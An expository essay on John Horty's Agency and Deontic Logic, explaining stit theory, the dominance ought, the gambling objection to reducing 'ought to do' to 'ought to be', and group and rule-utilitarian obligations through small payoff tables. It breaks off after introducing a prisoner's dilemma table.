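# John Horty's Agency and Deontic Logic (2001) on what agents ought to do

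## The book's question and its model of choice

*Agency and Deontic Logic* (Oxford University Press, 2001) is a short book by John Horty, a philosopher at the University of Maryland. Deontic logic is the logic of obligation, permission and related notions. Horty tries to state precisely, and then refute, an assumption that deontic logicians had often made, that a claim about what someone ought to do is really a claim about how things ought to be. On this assumption, Arthur ought to visit his mother just when it ought to be that Arthur visits his mother. Horty's replacement borrows from decision theory, the study of rational choice, and in particular from the case where the chooser has no probabilities to go on. Roughly, an agent's obligations come from comparing the available actions and ruling out any action if some alternative is sure to turn out at least as well and might turn out better.

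Horty introduced the book's central idea five years earlier in *Agency and obligation* (1996). That paper presents a logical operator for what an agent ought to do, based on this kind of comparison, and argues that it works better than equating "ought to do" with "ought to be". The book extends the idea to conditional obligations, groups and plans, and moves most of the proofs to an appendix. The logician Paul McNamara, in a review of *Agency and Deontic Logic*, classed the book as formal philosophy rather than pure deontic logic.

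Horty takes his theory of action from stit theory, a research programme that Nuel Belnap and Michael Perloff started in the 1980s. "Stit" is short for "sees to it that", and the theory expresses an action by attaching an agent to a whole sentence, as "Jane sees to it that the door is shut" attaches Jane to "the door is shut". Belnap (1991), in *Backwards and Forwards in the Modal Logic of Agency*, traced this approach back to Anselm of Canterbury, around 1100. Belnap also held that an obligation is always an obligation to see to something, so a theory of obligation that allows any other kind of sentence must be wrong. He went further in a footnote, writing that people who think there is no such thing as an "ought to be" "are probably right". Horty's book instead keeps both "ought to be" and "ought to do" and asks how they are related.

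### Standard deontic logic

The benchmark system has a single operator, O, read as "it ought to be that". It is interpreted using possible worlds, which are complete ways that things could be. Relative to any given world, some worlds are ideal, or "acceptable" in the wording of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006), and OA is true when A holds in all of them. So if A ought to be, and A logically implies B, then B ought to be as well. The theory also requires that there always be at least one ideal world. Since no world contains both A and not-A, the two can never both be obligatory. This consistency principle, OA → ¬O¬A, rules out a genuine dilemma in which someone must both do a thing and not do it. Every logical truth is also obligatory, which logicians mostly tolerate as a convenience.

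This system does not represent agents. O applies to "it rains" just as it does to "Arthur visits his mother", and the second sentence has no internal structure to mark it as something Arthur does. Peter Geach complained that deontic logicians therefore had little to say about the obligations of actual people. Bartha (2002), in a review of *Agency and Deontic Logic*, took the complaint seriously enough to describe the field as in "moderate crisis", and presented Horty's book as an answer to it. Horty's answer requires a model that distinguishes between something happening and someone making it happen.

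### One evening, four histories

A small invented case shows all the parts of the model. Jane and Tom share a flat and a houseplant, which will dry out overnight unless someone waters it. At the same moment, each decides whether to water it. Suppose everything else is already settled.

The model begins with moments. A moment is a momentary state of the whole world, not a second on the clock, and moments stand in an order of earlier and later. The order can fork toward the future but never toward the past, so that any moment has one past and possibly many futures. The idea goes back to the logician Arthur Prior. A history is one complete path through the resulting tree. Four histories pass through the moment of decision, m:

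| History | Jane | Tom | Plant has water by morning | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | waters | waters | yes | 6 |
| h2 | waters | does not | yes | 10 |
| h3 | does not | waters | yes | 10 |
| h4 | does not | does not | no | 0 |

The sentence "The plant will have water by morning" has no truth value at m alone. It is true at the moment-history pairs m/h1, m/h2 and m/h3, and false at m/h4. All sentences are evaluated at such pairs, even sentences about the past, whose truth value at m is the same on every history through m. A sentence is settled at m when it is true at m on every history through m. It is settled that Jane bought the plant last year, and we can assume it is also settled that the sun will rise tomorrow. The whole construction depends on denying that open statements about the future are already true or false, which is contested in philosophy.

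For each agent at each moment, the model divides the histories still possible into non-overlapping sets, and each set is an action available to that agent. Jane's actions at m are {h1, h2}, which is watering the plant, and {h3, h4}, which is leaving it alone. Tom's are {h1, h3} and {h2, h4}. Jane can narrow the four histories to two but not to one, because the rest depends on Tom. An agent with nothing to decide has a single action containing every history still possible. Belnap thought this might be the situation "most of us are in most of the time".

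This notion of action is thin. It leaves out intentions, and each set stands for everything the agent does at that moment taken together, so McNamara points out that it gives no account of a partial act such as calling someone. An action also cannot distinguish between histories that have not yet divided. If h2 forks next week depending on whether it rains, any action of Jane's tonight that contains one branch must contain the other.

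With several agents, the model also requires independence, which means that however one picks an action for each agent, at least one history must belong to all the actions picked. Belnap calls this the "Something Happens" condition. In the table, every pairing of Jane's actions with Tom's has exactly one history. If h1 were deleted, the condition would fail, because Jane's watering would make it impossible for Tom to water at the same moment, with no time for any influence to pass between them. The condition also limits which actions count as available. When two people lunge for the last free chair, they cannot both have "sits in the chair" as an available action at the same moment, because no history contains both actions, but each can lunge for it.

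Finally, each history has a number that represents how good it is. In the table, h1 scores only 6 because the plant gets too much water. Only the order of the numbers matters for the definitions, and a history keeps its number from one moment to the next. Horty can then restate the old "ought to be" by saying that A ought to be, at m, when A holds in all the best histories still possible at m. Here h2 and h3 are best. It ought to be that the plant has water, and it ought to be that exactly one of the two flatmates waters it. But Jane's watering the plant is not something that ought to be, because she does nothing in h3. If there are infinitely many histories, there may be no best one, and the definition needs a more careful form.

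The values stay fixed, but what ought to be can change because histories drop out as time passes. Ruhr University Bochum's course notes *Session 10* (2019) give an example from the book. Anne ought to fly to see her aunt, and if she does not go, she ought to call. At the start, the best history, worth 8, is one in which she makes the journey. Once she has failed to fly, that history is out of reach, and the best that remains is one in which she calls. Standard deontic logic notoriously has trouble with duties that arise from breaking other duties, but the tree model avoids this trouble in cases like Anne's, where the breach comes before the repair.

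McNamara objects to the restriction to what is still possible, because it is now settled that some children will die of starvation, and surely that ought not to be so. On Horty's definition, whatever is settled trivially ought to be, because it holds in all the remaining histories. One can reply that Horty means an ought that bears on present choice, but the words "ought to be" are not obviously limited in that way, and McNamara sees no reason why even a utilitarian should accept the limit.

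The model also gives each history only one number, the same for everyone. Bartha thinks this is the book's main limitation. It builds in the utilitarian assumption that histories rank the same by what is good for each agent as by what is good overall, so the model cannot represent a conflict between Jane's interest and the common interest. Bartha suggests letting the ranking vary from agent to agent, which the rest of the model would allow.

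### Seeing to it

The tree now has what it takes to say when an agent makes something the case. The simpler of the two definitions that matter for the book is the Chellas stit, or cstit, after the logician Brian Chellas, who put forward a close relative of it in 1969. Take a history h through m, and let K be the action of Jane's that contains h. Then

[Jane cstit: A] is true at m/h just when A is true at m/h′ for every history h′ in K.

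Jane sees to it that A when her action guarantees A, whatever else happens. Let A be "the plant will have water by morning". At m/h1 and m/h2 Jane sees to it that A, because the plant is watered in both histories in her action. The plant also gets water at m/h3, but Tom sees to it and Jane does not, because her action there also contains h4, where the plant goes dry. At m/h1 Jane and Tom each see to it that A, since either one's watering would have been enough.

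Oddly, on this account Jane sees to it that the sun rises tomorrow, because it rises in all four histories and so rises whichever action she performs. She also sees to it that two and two make four. Chellas's 1969 operator had the same feature, and Chellas (1992), in *Time and Modality in the Logic of Agency*, conceded that such results are "difficult to believe".

The deliberative stit, or dstit, removes it by adding a negative condition. [Jane dstit: A] is true at m/h when [Jane cstit: A] is true there and A is not already settled at m, meaning that A is false on some history through m. Jane still sees to the watering at h1, because the watering does not happen on h4, but she no longer sees to the sunrise. Franz von Kutschera published the idea in 1986, before Horty came to it. *The deliberative stit* (1995), by Horty and Belnap, gives the fullest treatment. Belnap and Perloff's "achievement"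 stit is instead evaluated at the moment of the result, and it is true if an earlier choice guaranteed the result when it might have failed.

With dstit, seeing to something does not mean seeing to all its consequences, which seems right. In Belnap's example, someone who sees to it that an injured man is bandaged does not thereby see to it that a man is injured, although the first implies the second. Dstit also covers omissions. In h3 and h4 Jane sees to it, in the deliberative sense, that she does not see to the watering, which is a reasonable account of refraining. McNamara, in the handbook chapter *Deontic Logic*, notes that this is equivalent to an older account by Georg Henrik von Wright, on which someone refrains from something when they are able to do it but do not.

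Horty works mainly with cstit, accepting the minor drawback that it counts an agent as seeing to it that the sun rises. Cstit obeys simpler laws, and either operator can be defined from the other once "settled" is available.

On these definitions, Jane is able at m to see to it that A when it is possible at m that she does so, that is, when at least one of her available actions guarantees A (and, for dstit, when A is not settled). She is able to see to it that the plant gets water, even at h4, where she leaves it alone. The plant may well go dry, but she is not able to see to it that it does, because Tom can always water it. She and Tom could see to it together, and the book extends the definitions to groups in the same way.

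### The gust of wind

On this account, an agent sees to something only if the action guarantees it, and McNamara thinks that requirement is too strong. The handbook chapter illustrates the problem with the "Windy Day Assassin", who shoots and hits a target when a random gust of wind could have blown the bullet off course, though none did. The assassin's shot contains two histories in which the target is hit and one in which the wind saves him. Because of that one history, the assassin does not see to it that the target is hit, even in the other two. McNamara says this "smacks of getting away with murder". Changing operators does not help, since cstit, dstit and the achievement stit all require the guarantee.

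McNamara also objects that under dstit nothing inevitable counts as anyone's doing, which rules out by definition the popular view that free action is compatible with determinism. John Locke imagined a man who gladly stays in a room without knowing that the door is locked. McNamara says that a person who deliberates perhaps must believe there is an alternative, but whether there must really be one is disputed.

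Horty's book adopts the framework without defending it against these objections. For a defence, McNamara refers readers to Belnap, Perloff and Xu's *Facing the Future* (2001), which came from the same press and incorporates some of Horty's earlier work. Belnap had already taken a position on outcomes like the assassin's in a 1991 paper, which calls "guaranteed by a prior choice" only a "useful approximation" to seeing to it, one that deliberately leaves out intention. Where a choice leaves a result open and the result then comes about, Belnap attributes it to Nature and not to the agent. Applied to the shooting, this means accepting McNamara's description and denying that it is absurd. On this view, the assassin saw to it that a bullet flew at you, and the rest was due to the still air. This is hard to accept as an account of who killed whom. Huffer's *Actions and outcomes* also discusses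 how stit theory handles uncertain outcomes.

For a theory of obligation, the problem affects some duties more than others. Not pulling the trigger guarantees that the shot never hits you, so the model can still express a duty to see to it that you are not shot, and the assassin breaks that duty by firing, even if the wind blows the bullet off course. The problem is worse for duties to bring something about. If a wave might always carry off the rope, nobody on the pier is able to see to it that the swimmer is saved. On Horty's account, nobody ought to do what they are unable to do, so the theory can require the people on the pier at most to throw the rope.

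## Whether "ought to do" reduces to "ought to be"

Horty calls the assumption he attacks the Meinong-Chisholm analysis, after the Austrian philosopher Alexius Meinong and the American Roderick Chisholm. According to *Deontic 'cocktail' according to E. Mally's receipt*, Horty traces it to several German and Austrian philosophers. In the tree model, it means that at a moment m, Jane ought to see to it that A exactly when she sees to it that A in all the best histories still possible at m.

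### The case for the reduction

The analysis simply places "it ought to be that" in front of "Jane sees to it that", so it needs no new notion of obligation. McNamara's review of *Agency and Deontic Logic* notes that the combination obeys every principle of standard deontic logic when the second operator is cstit. This fails for dstit, because nobody deliberatively sees to a logical truth.

"Ought implies can" also follows from the reduction. If Jane ought to see to it that A, then she sees to it that A in some best history, so she is able to. It also ought to be that A, because A is true whenever she sees to it that A.

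Peter Geach thought the analysis failed for symmetric relations such as dancing with someone. Fred dances with Ginger exactly when Ginger dances with Fred, so if "ought" applies to states of affairs, Fred ought to dance with Ginger exactly when Ginger ought to dance with Fred. That seems wrong. *Ought and agency* (Skibra 2022) describes a case in which Tom has promised Bill a dance and then ignored him all night. Tom ought to dance with Bill, but Bill has no obligation to dance with Tom.

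Horty defends the analysis against Geach's objection by distinguishing three sentences: "Fred and Ginger dance together", "Fred sees to it that they dance together" and "Ginger sees to it that they dance together". Only the first is symmetrical. The analysis puts "it ought to be that" in front of the second or the third, which are not equivalent. If Fred sees to the dancing in all the best histories and Ginger does not, then only Fred has an obligation.

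This is logically right, but McNamara finds the underlying model odd because neither dancer can see to it that they do not dance. By the independence condition, if Fred has an action that guarantees the dance, each of Ginger's actions must be compatible with it, so none of hers can guarantee that they don't dance. Horty's reply therefore gives Fred a duty to dance with Ginger only if she cannot refuse. If she can refuse, Fred cannot see to it that they dance and so, on this analysis, cannot be obliged to. His obligation would have to be to ask her, which doesn't save Geach's inference, since asking is even less symmetrical than dancing.

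### The gambling problem

Horty defends the analysis against Geach but rejects it because of an example about a bet. Jane has $5 and can stake it, double or nothing, on a coin toss. Only the money matters, and she has no information about the probabilities.

| History | Jane | Coin | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | gambles | falls her way | 10 |
| h2 | gambles | falls against her | 0 |
| h3 | refrains | falls her way | 5 |
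| h4 | refrains | falls against her | 5 |

In h1, the best history, Jane sees to it that she gambles. So it ought to be that she sees to it that she gambles, and by the Meinong-Chisholm analysis she ought to gamble. But nothing in the story obliges her to. An adventurous person might take the bet and a cautious one might not.

The analysis implies that Jane ought to gamble but not that she ought to win, because she cannot guarantee a win. Even if the value of h2 were lowered to minus a million, or a thousand more losing histories were added, h1 would still be the best history, so the analysis would still imply that Jane ought to gamble. Bartha's review of *Agency and Deontic Logic* calls it "doubly strange" that the conclusion holds whatever the probabilities.

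The problem is that Jane chooses an action rather than a history, and the best history may belong to the same action as a terrible one. The remedy, as Pigozzi and van der Torre (2017) put it in *Multiagent Deontic Logic and its Challenges from a Normative Systems Perspective*, is that if "ought to be" concerns the best histories, "ought to do" should concern the best actions. This requires a way to rank actions. Expected value would be one, but Horty thinks the necessary probabilities, especially those of other people's choices, are often unavailable or meaningless.

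### Ranking actions state by state

The simplest ranking compares two actions as wholes. One action is at least as good as another if every history in the first has a value at least as high as every history in the second. Horty shows that this misses some clear cases. Suppose Jane and Tom choose at the same moment, and the values are as follows:

| | Tom does a | Tom does b |
|---|---|---|
| Jane does 1 | 3 | 1 |
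| Jane does 2 | 4 | 2 |

Neither action is at least as good as the other when all their possible outcomes are compared, because action 1 can yield 1 or 3 and action 2 can yield 2 or 4, so each has a possible outcome that is worse than one of the other's. But action 2 is better whether Tom does a or b. Since Jane's choice doesn't affect Tom's, she is sure to do better with action 2. Decision theorists call this sure-thing reasoning, and Horty bases his definition of dominance on it.

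A state, for Jane at m, is the set of histories in which all the other agents make a given combination of simultaneous choices. Here there are two states, one for each of Tom's actions. If there are no other agents, the only state contains every history still possible.

Now let K and K′ be two of Jane's available actions. Then

K ≤ K′ if and only if, in every state S, each history in K ∩ S has a value no higher than that of each history in K′ ∩ S.

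K′ dominates K, written K < K′, when K ≤ K′ holds and K′ ≤ K does not. An optimal action is an available action that no other available action dominates. When Jane has finitely many actions, the dominance ought is then easy to define:

Jane ought to see to it that A, at m, just when every optimal action available to her at m guarantees A.

McNamara points out that, under the relation ≤, an action that might yield 10 or 0 within one state is not as good as itself, because one of its histories has a higher value than another. He asks whether an open future should have that consequence. This is an awkward use of "as good as", but it does not affect which actions are optimal, since no action can dominate itself.

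With infinitely many actions there may be no optimal action at all. Suppose a machine pays a charity one dollar for each unit of whatever whole number Jane types, and more money is always better. For every number there is a better one. "Every optimal action guarantees A" is then true of any A whatever, even a contradiction, because there are no optimal actions to serve as exceptions. Horty's general clause avoids this:

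Jane ought to see to it that A just when, for each available action K that does not guarantee A, there is an available action K′ that dominates K and guarantees A, and every action that dominates K′ also guarantees A.

So Jane ought to type a number above 100, because typing 101 is better than typing any number that is 100 or below, and every better option than 101 is also above 100. She has no obligation to type an even number, because every even number has a better odd number above it. Bartha gives what the review calls a rough version of the clause, which omits the last condition and requires only that each action failing to guarantee A be dominated by one that does guarantee it. By that test, Jane ought to type an even number and also ought to type an odd one. When there are finitely many actions, the general clause agrees with the simple one.

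Some later papers give only Horty's comparison of whole actions. Pigozzi and van der Torre describe that comparison as Horty's ordering, and Ramírez Abarca and Broersen (2019) also use it to define optimal actions in *A Logic of Objective and Subjective Oughts*. The omission makes no difference for a lone agent, but it matters when Tom also acts, because comparing whole actions makes both of Jane's actions in the last table optimal, so she has no obligation to do the better one.

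Horty's own definition has a similar limitation. It counts only other agents' choices as states, so if a coin took Tom's place in that table, all four histories would fall into one state and action 2 would no longer dominate. Horty acknowledges this as a simplification.

### How far the two oughts differ

Jane is the only agent in the gamble, so there is one state. Gambling might yield 10 or 0 and refraining yields 5, so neither action dominates the other. Both are therefore optimal, and since one guarantees that she gambles and the other that she does not, she has no obligation either way. Treating heads and tails as separate states would not change this, because gambling is better in one (10 against 5) and worse in the other (0 against 5). Jane also has no obligation to water the houseplant she shares with Tom, because watering is better if Tom does not water it and worse if he does.

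So something can be true of all the best histories without being what the agent ought to do. The converse also happens:

| | Tom does a | Tom does b |
|---|---|---|
| Jane does 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Jane does 2 | 10 | 5 |

Action 2 is as good as action 1 if Tom does a, and better if Tom does b, so it dominates. It is the only optimal action, and Jane ought to do it. But there are two best histories, both worth 10, and in one of them she does action 1. It is therefore false that it ought to be that she does action 2. On the Meinong-Chisholm analysis she has no obligation to choose it, though choosing action 1 exposes her to a loss for no possible gain. (The whole-action comparison gives no verdict here either, because the 10 in action 1 is higher than the 5 in action 2.)

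The two oughts can differ, but they cannot contradict each other, at least when there are finitely many actions and a best history exists. Suppose Jane ought to see to it that A, and consider any best history. If it lies in an optimal action, A is true in it. Otherwise, some optimal action dominates the action it lies in. In the same state, every history in the dominating action is at least as good as this best history, so it is also a best history, and A is true in it. Either way, A holds in at least one best history, so it cannot be that not-A ought to be.

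The replacement also keeps most of the logic that made the reduction attractive. *A Neutral Temporal Deontic STIT Logic* (van Berkel and Lyon 2019) gives axioms for an "ought to do" of this kind, on which obligations still pass to their logical consequences and ought still implies can. Its interpretation gives each agent some ideal choices at each moment, without using numerical values, and no choice contains both ideal and non-ideal outcomes. This last condition distinguishes it from the Meinong-Chisholm analysis, on which the ideal outcome h1 shares an action with h2. Horty has to give up the principle that whatever an agent ought to do also ought to be, since the last table is a counterexample.

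### Two objections to the gamble

McNamara thinks the gambling argument depends on a principle that Horty should have discussed. On Horty's account of "ought to be", if something ought to be, then whatever is necessary for it also ought to be. It ought to be that Jane wins, and she cannot win without gambling, so it ought to be that she gambles. But many deontic logicians doubt the principle because it has consequences such as Ross's paradox, in which "you ought to mail the letter" implies "you ought to mail the letter or burn it". If the principle fails, one can accept the Meinong-Chisholm analysis and still deny that Jane ought to gamble.

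This is a serious gap in the argument from the gamble, but the 10/0 against 10/5 case seems unaffected. On Horty's definition, something ought to be if and only if it holds in all the best histories. McNamara doubts that holding in all the best histories is sufficient. The second case uses only the claim that it is necessary, to show that it is not true that Jane's doing action 2 ought to be. A defender of the reduction would have to say instead that Jane may do action 1, perhaps on the ground that Tom will in fact do a, which is roughly how the orthodox ought works. Giving up McNamara's principle would also weaken the case for the reduction, since that case rested partly on keeping standard deontic logic, which includes the principle.

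Bartha objects that the values 10, 0 and 5 measure only Jane's winnings. If she wins $5, the bookie loses $5. If the bookie counts equally, all the outcomes are equally good, so every history is a best history and the Meinong-Chisholm analysis no longer implies that Jane ought to gamble. This objection affects Horty's example but not his argument, and Bartha repairs the example by changing the story. A government must decide whether to ban research that might give everyone cheap energy or might end in nuclear disaster. If cheap energy has the value 10, disaster 0 and a ban 5, the structure is the same as before. The best history is one in which the government allows the research, so on the Meinong-Chisholm analysis the government ought to allow it, however bad the disaster would be.

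### What "ought" applies to

Horty argues from truth conditions, describing a situation in which "it ought to be that Jane gambles" is true and "Jane ought to gamble" is false. In *Ought, Agents, and Actions*, Schroeder (2010) distinguishes "ought to be" from "ought to do" mainly on linguistic grounds. Schroeder holds that "ought" has an evaluative sense, which applies to propositions ("there ought to be world peace"), and a deliberative sense, which relates an agent to an action.

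Schroeder's Luckless Larry has lost his family, wife, job and health, and if there is any justice he ought to win the lottery. But nobody would tell him so if he asked what to do. His winning has none of the features of what someone ought to do in the deliberative sense. What someone ought to do in that sense bears directly on advice to them and settles their deliberation. It must be within their power, they are accountable if they fail to do it, and it is close to an obligation.

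Horty and Belnap can explain Larry's case with a single "ought". "Larry wins the lottery" might report something that happens to Larry or something he does, and a stit operator marks the second reading. Horty replies to Geach in the same way. Schroeder calls this the agency-in-the-prejacent theory (the prejacent is the sentence that "ought" applies to) and argues that it predicts the wrong readings. If the ambiguity were in "Larry wins the lottery", then "it ought to be that Larry wins the lottery" could also be advice to Larry, and it can't. Similarly, "Bill ought to kiss Lucy" can be advice to Bill, but "Lucy ought to be kissed by Bill" supposedly cannot, although Bill does the kissing in both. Schroeder concludes that the deliberative "ought" takes a real subject, like "wants" and unlike "seems".

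If Schroeder is right, the reduction fails even without Horty's gambling example. Schroeder also counts Horty, in the end, among the few philosophers who have resisted it. But some of Schroeder's evidence also counts against Horty's dominance ought. Suppose a pilot ought to bomb an ammunition factory and cannot do so without destroying a school. Every optimal action then guarantees that the school is destroyed, so on Horty's definition the pilot ought to see to that too. Schroeder thinks this is wrong for the deliberative "ought", because destroying the school is a side effect, not a means. In another case, which Schroeder takes from John Broome, Father Murphy has a duty to baptise Colleen, while Colleen ought to see to it that the holier Father O'Grady does it instead. These cannot both be true on the dominance ought, because independence makes any optimal action of Murphy's compatible with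 any optimal action of Colleen's, so their obligations can never conflict.

Chrisman (2012), in *'Ought' and Control*, replies that "ought" fails other grammatical tests for verbs like "wants". Someone who tries is a trier, but nobody is an "oughter". "Kissing Lucy was tried by someone" is passable English, but "Kissing Lucy was oughted by someone" is not. Both failures might be explained by the fact that "ought" is a defective verb, but "has to" is not defective and fails the same tests. Chrisman also doubts that only agents can be the subject of an advising "ought", since "rump roast ought to cook slowly" is good advice to a cook. Similarly, a director who tells the cast that this time Lucy ought to be kissed by Bill, not Tom, seems to be telling Bill what to do. Chrisman admits that these examples of advice are not decisive. The grammatical tests are harder to answer, but they bear more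 on Schroeder's syntax than on the distinction between the two kinds of claim, which Chrisman accepts.

Chrisman prefers a single meaning for "ought", on which something is necessary in light of some standard, and suggests that some standards are for situations and others for actions. This would not restore the reduction that Horty attacked, because the history in which Jane wins could be best by a standard for situations while keeping her $5 is permissible by a standard for actions. Skibra accepts that Schroeder's objections defeat the original agency-in-the-prejacent theory, but defends a revised version in which "ought" still applies to a clause containing an agency operator. This proposal concerns sentence structure and can be right whether or not Horty is. The gambling problem returns only if "ought" in that structure means that the clause is true in all the best histories.

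## Conditions, other people and later choices

The dominance ought, as defined so far, applies to a single agent at a single moment and assumes nothing about what anyone else will do. Horty extends it to conditional obligations, to groups, and to choices made over time, and each extension conflicts with some inference that seems valid.

### Obligations given a condition

To find what Jane ought to do given that B, Horty discards every history through the moment in which B is false, along with any action that has no histories left. He then compares the remaining actions state by state, as before. Jane ought to see to it that A, given B, when every optimal action guarantees A in the remaining histories.

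In the shared houseplant example, given that Tom doesn't water the plant, Jane ought to water it, because watering leads to a value of 10 and leaving it alone leads to 0. Given that he does water it, she ought to leave it alone, because watering leads to 6 and leaving it alone leads to 10. Putting an ordinary "if" in front of the unconditional ought would not give these results, because Jane has no unconditional obligation in any of the four histories, including those in which Tom doesn't water the plant.

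According to McNamara's review of *Agency and Deontic Logic*, Horty shows that a widely accepted kind of reasoning is not always valid. The reasoning is that if Jane ought to do something given B, and also ought to do it given not-B, then she ought to do it. The counterexample is another bet. Tom places a coin heads up or tails up, and at the same moment Jane bets on which it is or refrains.

| | Tom places heads | Tom places tails |
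|---|---|---|
| Jane bets on heads | 10 | 0 |
| Jane bets on tails | 0 | 10 |
| Jane refrains | 5 | 5 |

Given heads, betting on heads is the only optimal action, and given tails, betting on tails is, so in either case Jane ought to bet. But with no assumption about Tom, none of the three actions dominates another. Refraining is better than betting on heads given tails, and better than betting on tails given heads. It is therefore optimal, and Jane has no obligation to bet.

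This may look inconsistent, since dominance itself rests on sure-thing reasoning. But dominance compares one action with another in every state, whereas "Jane bets" covers two actions, and a different one is best in each state. If the same action had been the only optimal one both given heads and given tails, it would have dominated the others and Jane would have had to perform it. As things are, an adviser who told her to bet would have no answer when she asked which way. (The example has Tom choosing as Jane does. A coin already placed and hidden raises a different problem, about what she knows.)

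### The two drivers

Suppose Jane and Tom are driving toward each other on a one-lane road. It is too late to brake or signal, and each must either swerve or continue. There is only one direction in which to swerve, so they will collide if both swerve or if neither does.

| | Tom swerves | Tom continues |
|---|---|---|
| Jane swerves | 0 | 1 |
| Jane continues | 1 | 0 |

Neither of Jane's actions dominates the other, so under the dominance ought she has no obligation to swerve or to continue. The same is true of Tom.

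Many utilitarians hold that the right action is the one with the best results in the circumstances, and they count Tom's choice among Jane's circumstances. Horty represents this view with the orthodox ought. At a given history, Jane ought in the orthodox sense to see to it that A when every action that is optimal given what the others do in that history guarantees A. This is the conditional ought, with what the others actually do as the condition. If Tom continues, Jane ought to swerve, whether or not she does, and if he swerves, she ought to continue. As Pigozzi and van der Torre explain, the truth of an orthodox ought can therefore vary between histories through the same moment, which never happens with the dominance ought.

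In the coin bet, Jane ought in the orthodox sense to bet, because in each history the winning bet is her best action. The inference that failed for the dominance ought therefore holds for the orthodox ought. But dominance sometimes requires more than the orthodox ought does. In the earlier case, where one of Jane's actions yields 10 or 0 and the other yields 10 or 5, dominance requires her to choose the action that risks less. If Tom in fact makes the choice that gives 10 either way, she has no orthodox obligation to choose it.

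Horty connects the contrast between the orthodox and dominance oughts with moral luck, the influence of factors outside people's control on our moral judgements of them. The orthodox ought suits someone looking back, so after a crash in which she and Tom both continued, Jane can say from her hospital bed that she ought to have swerved. Under the dominance ought, which suits someone looking forward, Jane may regret her choice, but nobody can blame her for it, because either choice could have led to a collision. McNamara thinks this distinction matches, and perhaps explains, our wavering about such cases. It seems to allow both judgements to be true. But an obligation that depends on Tom's simultaneous choice is no use to Jane when she is deciding, and without that obligation she has nothing to guide her choice.

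Trusting another agent can sometimes give an agent an obligation that dominance alone does not. Bentzen (2011), in *Deontic Reasoning with Incomplete Trust*, imagines a Victim who must decide whether to resist an attacker and a Hero who must decide whether to help. The outcome is worth 4 if the Victim resists and the Hero helps, 3 if the Hero helps a passive Victim, 2 if neither acts, and 1 if the Victim resists alone. Helping is better whatever the Victim does, so the Hero ought to help. Resisting is better only if the Hero helps, so the Victim has no dominance obligation. But a Victim who trusts the Hero not to choose a dominated action can rule out the outcomes without help, and should then resist.

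Bentzen turns this into a series of oughts, one for each level of trust. Horty's ought is at the lowest level. To reach the next level, one removes every agent's dominated actions and compares those that remain. Some cases need several rounds; for example, a doctor fetching medicine may have to trust that her guide trusts her not to abandon the journey. If there are finitely many actions, the process eventually stops. Moving to a higher level can add obligations but never cancels any.

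But this process can start only if some action is dominated, and neither driver has a dominated action. Bentzen points out that conditional oughts cannot settle a pure coordination problem like this one either. Jane ought to swerve given that Tom continues, but this helps her only if she has some reason to think he will continue.

### What a group ought to do

In Horty's model, a group's action is a combination of simultaneous actions, one for each member. The states are the combined choices of everyone outside the group. The definitions of dominance, optimality and ought then apply to groups unchanged.

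Jane and Tom as a pair have four actions, each containing one history. The two actions with value 1 are optimal, and in both exactly one driver swerves. The pair therefore ought to see to it that exactly one of them swerves. Neither driver individually has this obligation, since neither can guarantee the result alone. Neither has an obligation to swerve or an obligation to continue.

What a group ought to do can differ from what its members ought to do even when there is a single best joint action, rather than a tie between two. Nair (2021), in *Deontic Logic and Ethics*, applies Horty's theory to a case from the philosopher Felix Pinkert. Ann and Ben own factories on the same river, each with 100 workers. Waste from either factory is enough to kill all the fish and ruin a fishing community of 100 people. If only one factory produces cleanly, it can't compete and its workers lose their jobs.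 The value of each outcome is the number of livelihoods that survive.

| | Ben pollutes | Ben produces cleanly |
|---|---|---|
| Ann pollutes | 200 | 100 |
| Ann produces cleanly | 100 | 300 |

Ann and Ben together ought to produce cleanly, which requires Ann to produce cleanly. But she has no dominance obligation to do so, because producing cleanly would be worse than polluting if Ben polluted. If Ben pollutes, her orthodox obligation is to pollute too. So when both pollute, they act wrongly as a pair, although each does what is right by the orthodox standard.

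Bartha's review of *Agency and Deontic Logic* reports Horty's proof that if a group's choice is right by the orthodox standard, so is each member's choice. Suppose that Ann, a member of the group, could have done better given what everyone else did. Then the group could also have done better by changing only Ann's part of its action, so the group's choice was not right.

That argument does not work for dominance, because a dominance comparison also depends on what other people might have done but didn't. The case of 10 or 0 against 10 or 5 is a counterexample. If Jane takes the riskier action and Tom makes the choice that gives 10, no joint action could have turned out better, so the pair has chosen optimally. Jane's own action is still dominated, so she does wrong by taking part in a faultless joint action. This result is less strange given that Jane took a needless risk and Tom's choice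 happened to save her from it.

Nair draws a more reassuring consequence from Horty's definitions. When one outcome is better than every other, the individuals cannot rule it out just by each doing what they ought. Each person's part in that outcome is undominated, since no alternative could do better when everyone else plays theirs. Ann and Ben may therefore both produce cleanly. But they may also both pollute, so this result falls well short of what the philosopher Fred Feldman called the principle of moral harmony, roughly that a group does best when all its members do what they ought.

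### Rule utilitarianism

Act utilitarians judge each action by its own results, while rule utilitarians judge it by the results of a general pattern of conduct it belongs to. In Horty's version of rule utilitarianism, an individual's action is right when it is their part in some optimal action of the group of all agents. McNamara compares this version to the "coordinated optimization" theory of Donald Regan, who wrote an influential book on utilitarianism and cooperation.

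By this standard Ann must produce cleanly, because the only optimal joint action is for both factories to do so. She must do so even if Ben is going to pollute, in which case the fish die anyway and her workers lose their jobs for nothing. On the dominance version of act utilitarianism, she may either produce cleanly or pollute. But the rule version is sometimes more permissive. It allows both of Jane's actions when one yields 10 or 0 and the other yields 10 or 5, since each is part of a joint action worth 10. The two drivers can also both act rightly under the rule version and still crash, because swerving and continuing each belong to an optimal joint action.

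Act and rule utilitarianism disagree about which actions are right, but Bartha singles out a result that makes versions of them compatible. If each theory classifies at least one of an agent's actions as right, some action is right on both. This can be shown for the dominance version with finitely many actions by considering Jane's part in an optimal joint action. If no alternative dominates her part, it is right on both theories. If some alternative does, she can switch to an optimal action that dominates it while everyone else's choice stays the same. The new joint action is at least as good as the old one, so it is also optimal, and Jane's new part in it is right on both theories.

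The orthodox version has no such guarantee. If Ben pollutes, Ann's only right action by the orthodox standard is to pollute, and her only right action by the rule standard is to produce cleanly. McNamara reports that some older arguments by Regan and Frank Jackson are sound for the orthodox version of act utilitarianism but not for the dominance version.

### One scale of value for everyone

Horty's proof about groups and their members depends on giving each history a single value that all agents share. Bartha objects that this leaves no room for the prisoner's dilemma, in which people who each pursue their own interest end up worse off than they could have been. Suppose that Jane and Tom are suspects who can confess or stay silent, with Jane's value listed first:

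| | Tom stays silent | Tom confesses |
|---|---|---|
| Jane stays silent | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Jane confesses | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

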